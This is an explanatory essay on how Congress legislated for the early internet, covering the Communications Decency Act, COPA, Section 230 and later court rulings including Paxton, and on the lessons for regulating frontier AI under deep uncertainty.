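# What Early Internet Lawmaking Reveals About Legislating for Frontier AI Under Deep Uncertainty

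## What were lawmakers facing in the 1990s?

The United States Congress passed its first major group of internet laws between 1996 and 2000. They dealt with pornography, copyright, children's privacy, taxes, electronic contracts, and who is legally responsible for what people post on someone else's website. Several remain in force. Most Americans were not yet online when Congress voted on the earliest of these laws, and Google was less than two months old when President Clinton signed the last of the 1998 laws. In 2025 and 2026 legislators turned to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People on several sides of the debate over how to legislate for it cite the 1990s, often to support opposite conclusions.

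### The internet of 1993 to 1998

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a research network that the US Defense Department started in 1969, and for two decades its main users were universities, laboratories and the military. It opened to everyone else with the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages, and browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator, which let people without technical training read those pages. *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, MIT, 1996) counted 130 websites in June 1993 and 100,000 in January 1996, the month before Clinton signed the first of the new laws. *The Emerging Digital Economy* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1998) tracked host computers, the machines with their own internet addresses, and *The Internet Circa 1998* (Pew Research Center, 2007) looked back at how many American adults went online.

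| Year | Host computers (July) | Websites | US adults online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.8 million | 130 (June) | – |
| 1994 | 3.2 million | 2,738 (June) | – |
| 1995 | 6.6 million | 23,500 (June) | – |
| 1996 | 12.9 million | 230,000 (June, estimate) | 23% |
| 1997 | 19.5 million | 650,000 (January, estimate) | 36% |
| 1998 | – | – | 41% |
| Source | U.S. Department of Commerce | Gray | Pew Research Center |

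Counts of users worldwide are much less reliable. When the House of Representatives announced its first public email system in June 1993, in a notice that Farber (1993) circulated as *Announcement of Electronic Mail System by House of Representatives*, it said the internet had over 12 million users. The Commerce Department later gave a figure of three million for 1994. The two offices were presumably counting different things, perhaps because one included people who only had email. The department admitted that "reliable economy-wide statistics are hard to find". By spring 1996, the three federal judges in *ACLU v. Reno* (1996), in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, accepted an estimate of as many as 40 million users, with 200 million expected by 1999.

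Being online in 1995 usually meant subscribing to America Online, CompuServe or Prodigy. A subscriber's computer dialed a local telephone number to reach the company's own network, where staff organized the content, and could connect from there to the wider internet. Lawmakers of the time probably pictured an online service as a company with paying customers and some control over what they saw. *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995), a Times Mirror Center survey of 4,005 people, found that nearly 12 million Americans subscribed to such services, but only 3% of the public had ever visited the Web. Only a fifth of online users went online every day, and 32% said they would miss it "a lot", compared with 54% of cable television subscribers. A lawmaker could reasonably have concluded from those answers that the internet was a hobby.

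The internet was also slow. The most common home modem moved 28,800 bits per second, and the Commerce Department calculated that a three-and-a-half-minute video clip would take 46 minutes to download. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, counted about 375,000 subscribers to fast connections in late 1998, or 0.3% of households. Online commerce was just starting. Amazon sold less than $16 million of books in 1996 and $148 million in 1997. The law blog TechnoLlama dates Amazon and Yahoo to 1994, eBay to 1995 and Google to 1998. Facebook launched in 2004, after every statute in the list below.

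Members of Congress were learning about the internet at the same time as their voters. The House's history *Electronic Technology in the House of Representatives* records that members in the 1993 email pilot answered constituents' emails by post. About 40 members had websites in August 1995. In September 1996, seven months after the first big internet law, *Congress Now Posts Its Politicking on Internet* (Los Angeles Times, 1996) reported that fewer than half of House members had published an email address. Vern Ehlers, a Michigan Republican and physicist, was teaching computer basics to about 80 of them. Few members could check a witness's account of the internet against their own experience. Their inexperience is weak evidence about the quality of the laws, since a legislator can judge a banking bill without having run a bank.

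### The statutes

Nine pieces of legislation come up repeatedly in the history of this period. Only the oldest predates the Web.

- 1986: the Stored Communications Act limits when a company may disclose the electronic messages it holds for others, and when the government may demand them.
- February 1996: the Telecommunications Act rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies.
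- February 1996: the Communications Decency Act, Title V of that act, made it a crime to send or display indecent material online to people under 18.
- February 1996: Section 230, a part of the Decency Act, shields online services from liability for what their users post.
- October 1998: the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects internet service providers from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement, on certain conditions.
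- October 1998: the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13.
- October 1998: the Child Online Protection Act made it a crime for commercial websites to give minors access to material "harmful to minors".
- October 1998: in the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), the U.S. Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years.
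- June 2000: the E-SIGN Act gives electronic signatures and contracts the same legal force as paper ones.

Congress also passed other internet laws. *Technology-Related Legislation of the 105th Congress* (1998), by the law firm Venable, covers both the bills that passed and the many that did not. *Internet* (2001), a Congressional Research Service report published that January, has an appendix of about five pages listing the relevant laws of the previous four years. Both children's laws of 1998 and the tax act were part of a single emergency spending bill, according to a summary from International Information Programs, a State Department office, so members who voted to keep the government funded also voted for all three.

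### How a statute takes effect

Prosecutors apply criminal laws after the president signs them. Private parties apply other laws by suing under them or by raising them as a defense when sued. Congress often leaves the details to an agency through delegated rulemaking, which means giving the agency power to write and change detailed rules within a statute. Under the children's privacy act, for example, the Federal Trade Commission writes the rules on what counts as a parent's consent. Congress can also give an agency very little power. Under the Decency Act, the FCC could describe good ways to keep minors away from indecent material, but it could not approve those methods or enforce anything.

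Courts then decide what the words mean and whether the Constitution allows them. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Decency Act on the day Clinton signed it, and the Philadelphia judges blocked its main provisions four months later. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). The justices relied heavily on the lower court's findings about how the internet worked and noted the lack of detailed findings from Congress. Congress wrote a replacement, the Child Online Protection Act, the following year, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

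For decades, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so lawmakers in 1996 could leave more unsaid than lawmakers can today. *Congress Takes Up an Old Problem* (Jamison, 2026) points out that recent Supreme Court decisions have cut back this deference, so the FCC can no longer impose net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, without explicit direction from Congress. A legislature that wants an agency to keep an AI law current now has to say so in the text.

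A federal law may also displace state law. Lawyers call this preemption. "Floor" preemption sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force, while broader preemption removes state rules altogether. The tax act was a moratorium, a temporary ban on making or enforcing a kind of law. While it lasted, no state or city could impose a new tax on internet access.

Its three-year term also made it an example of a sunset clause, which ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress passed the first extension in November 2001, after the original term had already run out (Nellen, 2004, *Internet Tax Moratorium Update*). A review clause requires a body to re-examine a rule at set intervals, but the rule stays in force even if Congress does nothing. For instance, Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act requires the FCC to keep assessing whether fast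 connections are reaching all Americans in reasonable time. The FCC's *Section 706 Advanced Services Inquiry* had produced a fifth report by March 2008.

Drafters also have to choose how closely to tie a rule to current technology. A technology-neutral rule states a duty or a result without naming a particular technology. The Decency Act used both approaches in its safe harbors, the provisions that protect a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. One protected anyone who took reasonable and effective steps to keep minors out by any method feasible under "available technology", wording that could cover new inventions. Another protected anyone who asked for a verified credit card, a debit account or an adult access code. This one was easier to comply with because a website owner could tell at once whether the site qualified.

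### Deep uncertainty and the dilemma of control

An insurer faces ordinary uncertainty: it does not know which houses will burn but has a good idea how many. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, reserves the term "deep uncertainty" for worse cases, in which analysts lack, or the parties to a decision dispute, at least one of the following: a model of how the main forces affect each other, the probabilities to put on the key variables, and a way to value the possible outcomes.

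On this definition, the number of internet users was the easy part to predict. The judges' figure of 200 million for 1999 turned out fairly close. *Digital Economy 2000* (2000), a later Commerce Department report, counts 304 million people online in 2000, almost 80% more than the year before, which implies about 170 million in 1999. But nobody could say what those people would be doing online. The same judges sorted online communication into six kinds: email, mailing lists, newsgroups, live chat, remote use of another computer, and the retrieval of documents. They warned that the methods were "constantly evolving", and they were right. Newsgroups and chat rooms foreshadowed social media, but none of the six kinds covered a company that ranks other people's posts for billions of readers and sells advertising beside them. People also disagreed about values. In the 1995 Times Mirror survey,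 52% of the public favored laws against online pornography and 41% opposed them.

Lempert and colleagues argue that a policy tuned to the single best forecast is fragile in such conditions. They recommend that governments look for robust strategies, which do reasonably well across many plausible futures and under the values of many parties. They note that these strategies often adapt as information comes in.

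Collingridge (1980) had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The social control of technology*. The book's "dilemma of control" is that a technology's social effects are hard to know while it is young and easy to steer, and by the time they are clear, the technology has become hard to change. The policy blog Technology Liberation Front quotes the book's best-known line in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the growing difficulty of change to the groups that gather around a technology and develop an interest in keeping it as it is.

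The dilemma involved more than the speed of lawmaking. Even a Congress able to legislate overnight would not have known what to forbid in 1995. Technology Liberation Front understates the dilemma by treating it as, in a sense, a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law.

Collingridge proposed preferring decisions that people can easily reverse or correct, instead of trying to forecast better. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument, which includes keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and curbing the dogmatism of experts. Enthusiasts for flexible law tend to overlook that a rule that is easy to change is also hard to plan around, and internet companies in the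 1990s were asking Congress for predictability.

According to Jamison, Congress organized the Telecommunications Act around landlines, dial-up connections and separate industries when cable and telephone companies were already turning into internet companies. This problem differs from Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns effects that nobody can foresee, because Congress knew these industries well but wrote rules for them as they were changing. Jamison concludes that any detailed framework risks being out of date before long. The statutes listed above are a fair test of that conclusion, because some aged far better than others.

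Legislators considering frontier AI face both difficulties. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on text, images and computer code, until the model can write, program, answer questions and carry out multi-step tasks. Developers cannot fully predict what a finished model will be able to do, so they find out by testing it, and sometimes users find out first. Specialists disagree about how a given ability would lead to harm and how likely that is, and people who agree on both still disagree about how much innovation to give up for safety. Meanwhile, businesses, schools and government offices are building the models into their work, which is how Collingridge's second difficulty begins. Some drafters have responded by writing a measurable proxy for danger into the law, such as the amount of computation used in training.

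Such a stand-in is a premise, a factual assumption about technology or markets on which a legal rule depends. Every statute on the list has premises, though few of them appear in the text. For each law, it is useful to ask what its drafters assumed, whether the assumption held, and who noticed if it did not.

The Commerce Department's 1998 report greatly overstated the growth of internet traffic. It said traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing roughly twelvefold a year, a figure that came from UUNET, a company that sold internet capacity. Six months later, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998), by two researchers at AT&T, put the real growth at about 100% a year. Odlyzko's later paper, *Internet growth*, found that the faster rate had held only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. It calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end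 of 2000 would have meant about 1.5 million bits per second for every user around the clock, when most users had modems that could carry 28,000. Yet Reed Hundt, who had chaired the FCC until 1997, still wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic in 1999 "was doubling every 90 days".

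## Why did the first bans on indecent material online fail?

Congress tried twice in the 1990s to keep sexual material online away from children, first through the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act and then through the Child Online Protection Act. Courts blocked both laws before the government enforced them, though hardly anyone in the lawsuits disputed their aim. The first law made everyone who published online responsible for keeping minors out, but most publishers could not tell minors from adults. The second corrected that but failed on a different factual question, whether filters on home computers would work as well. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law with much the same aim, partly because six justices thought the internet had changed dramatically.

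### The blue book and the Senate vote

Jim Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced the first version of the Decency Act on February 1, 1995. Federal law already punished people who used the telephone to harass others or to sell recorded sexual messages to minors, and Exon wanted to extend those rules to computers. Wagner (1995) told European readers in *The 'Exon Bill'* that the bill did little more than that.

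The Congressional Record (1995) carries the speech in which Exon presented his evidence to a nearly empty chamber on the afternoon of Friday, June 9. He had brought what he called the blue book, a collection of listings and pictures that he said anyone could get for free. He read out many bulletin board titles, offered to show the book to any colleague, and repeated that a child could reach the worst of it in a few clicks. He also mentioned a 12-year-old boy who had called a television show to thank him. Exon, who did not claim to be an expert, had two charts. One showed the internet as he understood it, with homes, museums and pornography all connected. The other showed it under his law, with the pornography off to one side, where adults could still pay for it by credit card.

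He argued that the material reached the open internet because commercial pornographers posted free samples as advertising, much as cinemas show trailers. If so, the businesses responsible already took credit cards and could comply by moving the samples behind the payment page. But Exon promised that the amendment would have no "noncommercial loophole", because so much of the material was free. It therefore applied to anyone who knowingly made an indecent communication available to a person under 18. A student posting to a discussion group faced the same penalty as a company, up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

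Exon had heard the constitutional objections. He said he had revised the text to meet concerns from the Justice Department and First Amendment scholars, and that he was "very confident" it would survive in court. If it did not, he told the Senate, Congress "would have to start all over again". Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wanted a study of the internet before Congress created any new crimes. Exon was happy to have both a study and a law, but he likened a study alone to punting in football.

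The Senate chose between them on June 14, by a vote of 84 to 16 (Thaler, 1995, *From the Senate floor*). An activists' alert in the Fun_People Archive (1995) reported that the debate lasted 90 minutes and that Senate offices received many calls, almost all against Exon. The Commerce Committee had held long hearings the year before, but they covered telecommunications as a whole.

The Senate's text protected publishers who took good-faith steps to keep minors out, "according to such procedures as the Commission may prescribe by regulation", so the FCC could have kept the list of acceptable methods up to date. Congress dropped that power before Clinton signed the act the following February, so a publisher who relied on anything other than a card or an access code would find out only at a criminal trial whether that method counted.

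### The Rimm study

*Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway*, the most notorious evidence of that summer, came too late for the Senate vote. Marty Rimm did the research at Carnegie Mellon University and published it in the Georgetown Law Journal. Time based its "Cyberporn" cover story, dated July 3, 1995, on the study.

Rimm had surveyed 917,410 images, descriptions, stories and animations. Most came from 68 "adult" bulletin boards, private computers that customers dialed directly. According to ClariNews (1995), an online news service, such boards made people prove that they were over 18 and then pay for each image. So most of the study described material from boards that already checked ages, which is what Exon wanted everyone else to do.

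Rimm's number for the internet itself was much smaller. Pornographic image files made up about 3% of messages on Usenet, the internet's network of discussion groups, and Usenet carried 11.5% of internet traffic. Wordyard (1995), a newspaper-style column from that July, multiplied the two figures and got less than half of 1% of internet traffic. This estimate is rough because a picture takes up far more space than a typed message, and the column granted that Rimm's argument about file sizes was persuasive.

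That summer Donna Hoffman, a management professor at Vanderbilt University, and her colleague Thomas Novak posted a long critique on the Web, which they later republished. *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (Hoffman and Novak, 2003) rejected both the study's methods and its reasoning. Critics mainly objected that a sample of commercial pornography boards could not support claims about an "information superhighway". Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, likened it to judging all of print from the adult bookstores of Times Square. According to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, Hoffman had told the magazine's writer her doubts before the story ran, but readers never heard about them. EFF also thought it illogical for Time to present the study both as the first of its kind and as proof of a trend toward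 more extreme images. A single study can cover several years, however, which weakens this objection.

Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the story, recalled twenty years later that journalism schools had assigned it as an example of what not to do (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015).

Rimm's study may have helped the indecency language survive while the House and Senate settled the final text, but it cannot explain the 84 votes. Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995) shows Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, entering the Time article into the record on June 26, twelve days after the vote, while promoting a bill of his own. He told the Senate that 83.5% of some 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", were pornographic, mistaking the contents of the adult boards for the contents of the internet. Hoffman blamed the cover story for the mistake. The head of the Christian Coalition also cited Rimm. The senators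 who cast the 84 votes had the blue book, which was good evidence that the material existed and was free. It did not show how often children came across the material, or what a publisher would have to do to keep them out.

### Two premises before the Philadelphia judges

*The Communications Decency Act*, Exon's law journal commentary, rests the act on a "simple premise", that giving pornography to children is as wrong on a computer as anywhere else. Judges on every side accepted this moral claim, but the act's factual premises were more open to challenge.

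One premise was that the internet resembled the media Congress already regulated. Exon talked mostly about the telephone and the mail, but a comparison to broadcasting would have helped him most in court, because the Constitution allows the government more control over indecency there than in print. The telephone was an awkward precedent because the Supreme Court had struck down a blanket ban on indecent recorded phone messages in 1989, and Congress had replaced it with a narrower law. Exon's staff left that law untouched as an "insurance policy" in case the new one failed. The other premise was that someone who sends or posts a message can find out how old the reader is.

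A week after the ACLU sued, a judge in Philadelphia suspended part of the act because the word "indecent" was too vague. Under the act, a panel of three judges would hear the challenge, and the government promised not to prosecute anyone until the panel had ruled. A second group of plaintiffs, led by the American Library Association, included America Online, Apple, Microsoft and the main newspaper associations.

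The United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania then built its record quickly. The two sides negotiated a list of undisputed facts, which supplied the first 48 of the court's findings. Witnesses gave their main evidence in writing, so the judges could spend the five hearing days in March and April mostly on cross-examination. ACLU counted 15 witnesses for the plaintiffs. The judges heard final arguments on May 10 and ruled on June 11. They wrote three separate opinions on the law but agreed on a single set of facts. In the Senate, the two camps had not been required to agree on a description of the internet before debating what to do about it.

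Several findings bore on the second premise. Anyone with a computer costing less than $1,500 could run a website, and there was no central point from which to control what people published. Usenet had groups on more than 15,000 subjects and took in almost 100,000 new messages a day. Computers automatically passed each message on to others until it had reached about 200,000 machines around the world. Most groups had no moderator, and people could typically add themselves to mailing lists. Many users, such as college students, got online without paying and so without showing anyone a credit card. A person who posted to a Usenet group therefore did not know who would read the message and had no opportunity to ask.

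The ACLU noted in a later brief that the government did not dispute these findings on appeal, so the U.S. Supreme Court could treat them as settled when it ruled in 1997.

The justices rejected the broadcasting comparison. Online speech gets the same high protection as print, according to the First Amendment encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University. The government therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that this test requires proof that a law is the least speech-restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

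The act failed for two reasons. "Indecent" and "patently offensive" covered a great deal of nonpornographic material with educational value, and the safe harbors did not work for most of the people who needed them. The Supreme Court found that in many cases "existing technology did not include any effective method" of keeping minors out without shutting out adults as well. Commercial pornography sites were already using credit card checks, but people who published for free could hardly do the same. Exon may well have been right about merchants and their free samples, but his law protected the merchants, who could check ages, and left everybody else at risk of prison.

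### A narrower law and an older record

Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which addressed the Court's objections almost point by point. The law exempted noncommercial publishers. It defined material as "harmful to minors" by applying the legal test for obscenity (a sexual appeal, offensive depiction, and no serious value) from a minor's point of view. A site that asked for a credit card or a digital certificate of age had a defense. A federal judge in Philadelphia blocked the law soon after it passed, and it stayed blocked.

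The act also set up a commission to study ways of protecting children and report by October 2000. This was close to Leahy's idea, except that Congress had already defined the crime. Congressional leaders appointed 16 members from industry, according to IT Law Wiki's *Commission on Online Child Protection*, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Departments of Commerce and Justice each sent a nonvoting official. The COPA Commission examined methods including filters, ratings, age checks and a separate zone of internet addresses, and scored them on factors including privacy, the cost to lawful publishers and the effect on free speech. Its chairman, Donald Telage, had already said that "there is no magic bullet", according to the Associated Press' *Antismut group readies report* (2000). He also said the commission would propose an independent bureau to test filtering software, which would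 have given Congress and the courts regular new evidence.

The members agreed unanimously on the final recommendations, though the personal statements they attached differed widely. They asked for more money to enforce existing obscenity laws and raised the idea of rules against enticing children to adult sites, but they did not ask Congress for a new statute.

When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2004 as *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the government had to show that encouraging parents to install filters would protect children less well than the criminal law did. It had not done so, and the majority pointed out that Congress's own commission had rated filters more effective. The defense for sites that checked ages did not help much either, because a publisher who had checked them properly might still have to prove it at trial.

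The justices also worried that their evidence was out of date. The trial judge had made his findings in 1999, and by 2004 the record was "over five years" old and did not reflect "current technological reality". The majority therefore left the law blocked and sent the case back for a full trial on current facts. The trial judge struck the law down in 2007, and an appeals court agreed in 2008. In January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal, ending ten years of litigation during which the law never took effect.

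### The reversal in *Paxton*

Courts cannot update a factual finding on their own initiative. A legislature has to pass another law, and someone has to sue over it. Congress did not try a third time after 2009, so the 2004 decision, which relied on facts from 1999, remained the Supreme Court's latest ruling on the subject for two decades.

Texas reopened the question in 2023 with a law requiring commercial websites to verify that each visitor is at least 18 if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites must check government identification or records of transactions. A site that does not comply can owe $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access. At least 21 other states have similar laws. A trial judge blocked the Texas law under strict scrutiny, citing filters as a less restrictive alternative, much as the Supreme Court had in 2004.

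In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, that requiring proof of age is an ordinary way to do so, as with alcohol or fireworks, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method. Thomas distinguished the two earlier federal laws, the Communications Decency Act and the Child Online Protection Act, as outright bans that allowed age checks only as a defense after someone had been charged.

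The majority also argued that the internet had changed greatly since the earlier cases were decided. In 1999 two in five American households had internet access at home, most of them over a dial-up line, and video on demand was still mostly an idea. In 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone and 93% went online several times a day. Pornhub alone added 1.36 million hours of material in 2019. Thomas wrote that the justices of 1997 and 2004 "could not have conceived of these developments". He acknowledged that new technology does not make old precedents lapse, but read these ones as limited to the facts of their time.

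Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the technology had changed and that the change might matter. She argued that new facts could affect whether a state had found the least restrictive method, which is why the 2004 majority asked for newer evidence, but not which test applied. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws like this one four times. She thought Texas might well pass strict scrutiny, since filters may really be worse than age checks.

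She also disputed the comparison with a shop. Showing a card at the door of a club leaves no record, but a website operator who collects identification might sell it, lose it to hackers or have to hand it over to a court. The trial judge had put the cost to websites at $40,000 or more per 100,000 checks. Kagan called the difference between a defense and a requirement that the state must prove "but a smidge".

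Kagan's argument about technology is stronger. Teenagers' widespread use of smartphones is a strong reason for a state to act, but it has little bearing on how much an age check burdens adults. It is also hard to find a premise from the 1990s that has since become false. The Texas law covers only commercial sites with a large share of sexual content, and the Court had accepted in 1997 that commercial pornographers could check ages. The law does not cover the people who could not, such as those posting to discussion groups. Better drafting therefore explains some of the change in outcome, but not all of it, since the 1998 act also covered only commercial publishers.

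The majority used the old findings selectively. It treated the 1999 record as too dated to settle which test applied, but relied on it to show that age checks were practical, citing the trial judge's finding that tens of thousands of pornographic sites already had a service that checked passports or driver's licenses. It did not answer whether filters protect children as well as age checks do, the question on which the 2004 majority had wanted new evidence. Thomas wrote that under intermediate scrutiny the law would stand even if the alternatives were equally or more effective.

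Critics disagree about how far the decision reaches. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* describes it as an outcome in search of a rationale. EFF also thinks the decision is wrong, but stresses that its reasoning covers certain sexual material, not online age limits in general.

The new ruling also has technical details that may become outdated. The pornography companies argued that the Texas law rules out newer ways of checking age, such as face scans, which they considered less of a threat to privacy than handing over identification. Texas said its law allows these methods, and the majority did not decide which side was right.

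## Why has Section 230 outlasted the internet it was written for?

Section 230 became law on the same day as the ban on indecent material online. It has outlived the ban by almost thirty years, and courts must now decide whether it covers companies whose software writes the text itself. The ban could work only if publishers could tell children from adults. Section 230 did not depend on any such ability because it required nothing of online services.

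### Two rulings in New York

American defamation law had long held publishers and distributors of other people's words to different standards. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for any defamatory material it prints, including letters from readers. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or should have known that the material was defamatory. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it carried an outside newsletter without reviewing it.

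In May 1995 a New York state judge reached the opposite result for CompuServe's competitor in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. An anonymous user of a Prodigy bulletin board had accused the investment bank Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the bank sued for $200 million. (Its founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) Prodigy had guidelines against insulting posts, software that screened for obscenity, and staff who could delete messages. The judge held that these efforts made it a publisher, even though its users posted more than 60,000 messages a day. The ruling made a service that ignored its users' posts legally safer than one that moderated them.

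### How Cox and Wyden drafted their answer

Christopher Cox, a California Republican who built his own computers and used both services, read about the Prodigy case in the news. In *The Origins and Original Intent of Section 230*, Cox (2020) recalls a lunch with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, at which the two agreed to look for an issue so new that their colleagues had not yet taken sides. They introduced their bill on June 30, 1995, sixteen days after the Senate voted for Exon's ban. According to an EFF timeline, the bill never left subcommittee, so they offered it on August 4 as an amendment to the House telecommunications bill.

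No member claimed the ten minutes reserved for opponents, and the chair gave the time to Wyden. Cox called the New York rulings "backward" and cited Time's "Cyberporn" story as a reason for parents to worry. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, compared Exon's approach to holding a mailman liable for what is inside a plain brown envelope. The amendment passed 420 to 4. An unofficial copy of the Congressional Record lists Hunter, Smith of New Jersey, Souder and Wolf as the four opponents.

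Cox's claim that the House passed its bill with his amendment "and without Exon" is misleading. *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995), a mailing-list post from that August, reports that on the same day the House adopted a package of changes that included indecency crimes much like Exon's. The package also contained some forty unrelated amendments, which in the post's estimate were why most members voted for it. In December, House lawmakers agreed to make it illegal for a company to knowingly transmit sexually explicit material, according to an Associated Press story that Allen (1995) forwarded to another mailing list. The House therefore had its own ban to bargain with.

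Cox is more convincing on how the two measures came to share an act. The Senate's negotiators did not want the 84 senators who had voted for Exon's amendment to be accused of reversing themselves on pornography, so they accepted Cox and Wyden's text on condition that Exon's went in too. Staff then grouped both under one title, which made Cox and Wyden's text a section of the Communications Decency Act, the measure Cox had written it to defeat.

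Accounts also differ on who influenced the wording. Cox says that no company or lobbyist contacted him, and that he and Wyden heard nothing from the leading services, among which he names Prodigy and CompuServe. *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* (Goldman, 2026) gives America Online (AOL) a key role, because terms such as "interactive computer service" match that company's odd jargon. Both accounts could be true if AOL's people spoke to someone other than Cox.

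The negotiators improved the text in at least one respect. According to the Congressional Record for August 4, the House version covered services that connect users "via modem" and barred any FCC regulation of the internet. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported the amendment but had a reservation about the FCC clause because telephone and cable service might one day converge with the internet. The final law omits both the reference to modems and the bar on the FCC.

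### Two clauses and a list of exceptions

Section 230 has two operative clauses, either of which would have helped Prodigy. The better known is the 26-word subsection (c)(1), under which no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects services that act in good faith to restrict material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and those that give others the tools to do so.

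The protection does not cover a service's own words. The law defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a website that helps to write an unlawful post can lose its protection for that post. The section also leaves in force federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, and any state law consistent with the section. In *AI and digital governance*, Chaudhry also lists sex trafficking law, an exception Congress added in 2018. The Take It Down Act of 2025 created a system for removing intimate images after a complaint, and Goldman thinks it overrides Section 230 as well.

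### How a court finished the drafting

Section 230 forbade courts to treat a service as a publisher or speaker, but it did not mention distributors, such as bookshops, which could be sued for knowingly selling a libel. It therefore left open whether a person who told a service about a defamatory post could sue if the service did not remove it.

In 1995, anonymous AOL users posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Ken Zeran's telephone number. He complained to AOL, more posts appeared, and he sued. In November 1997, the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 barred his claim. The judges reasoned that a service liable for every post it had been told about would have to investigate each complaint or, more easily, delete whatever anyone complained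 about.

That was a plausible policy judgment about the internet of 1997, but Congress had not clearly made it. Goldman recalls that the industry was unsure what Section 230 meant before the *Zeran* rulings, and that executives had been too worried about going to prison under the indecency ban to celebrate it. Courts elsewhere followed *Zeran*, and its broad reading became so familiar that a 2026 anniversary essay by CEPA, a policy institute, describes the law as having "codified" the ruling, although the law was passed 21 months earlier. Sharp-Wasserman (2018), in *Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act and the Common Law*, notes that courts have applied the clause with "rigid consistency" to disputes ranging from defamation to housing discrimination and human trafficking. Rozenshtein, in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, blames both Congress and the courts and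 finds "no perfect solution" to their mistakes in those years.

### The filters that parents would buy

One of the law's two premises was that users and the market would supply the filtering. Wyden brought blocking software to the House floor and told members that parents could buy it on a quick trip to the computer store. Cox predicted that every user would soon be able to tailor what they saw to their own tastes. The Orange County Register (1995) endorsed the amendment because it expected the market to improve such programs until parents no longer needed to be computer experts to use them.

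Companies did sell filters, and the Supreme Court relied on their availability when it kept the Child Online Protection Act blocked in 2004. But the filtering that most affects people now happens inside a few large services, which decide what to remove and what to show each user next. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, say that many technology companies face "justified criticism" for doing too little about illegal content.

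This mistake did not stop the law from working, because a service keeps its protection whether or not parents install any controls. Cox also told the House that technology would eventually let companies price internet use by the packet, to prevent overcrowding, but the statute did not depend on that either. The mistake about parental controls does weaken the case for the law, because members who heard Wyden were voting for both protection for services and control for parents, and parents received much less control than he had described.

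### Other people's words

The other premise was that online services carry what other people write. That largely described Prodigy's bulletin boards. It is less accurate for a service whose algorithm predicts what each user will watch and recommends it. The words or pictures still come from someone else, but the service chooses who sees them.

For years courts treated a platform's choice of what to recommend as ordinary publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019) the Second Circuit held that Section 230 covered algorithms that suggested content to users. The Supreme Court considered the same question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a suit by the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks. The family said that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Court declined to decide whether Section 230 applied, because it had just ruled unanimously in a companion case, *Twitter v.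 Taamneh*, that such claims did not amount to aiding terrorism. Wyden and Cox acknowledge that the companies did not win because of Section 230, but say the decisions brought legal certainty. That is a generous reading, because the Court left open whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

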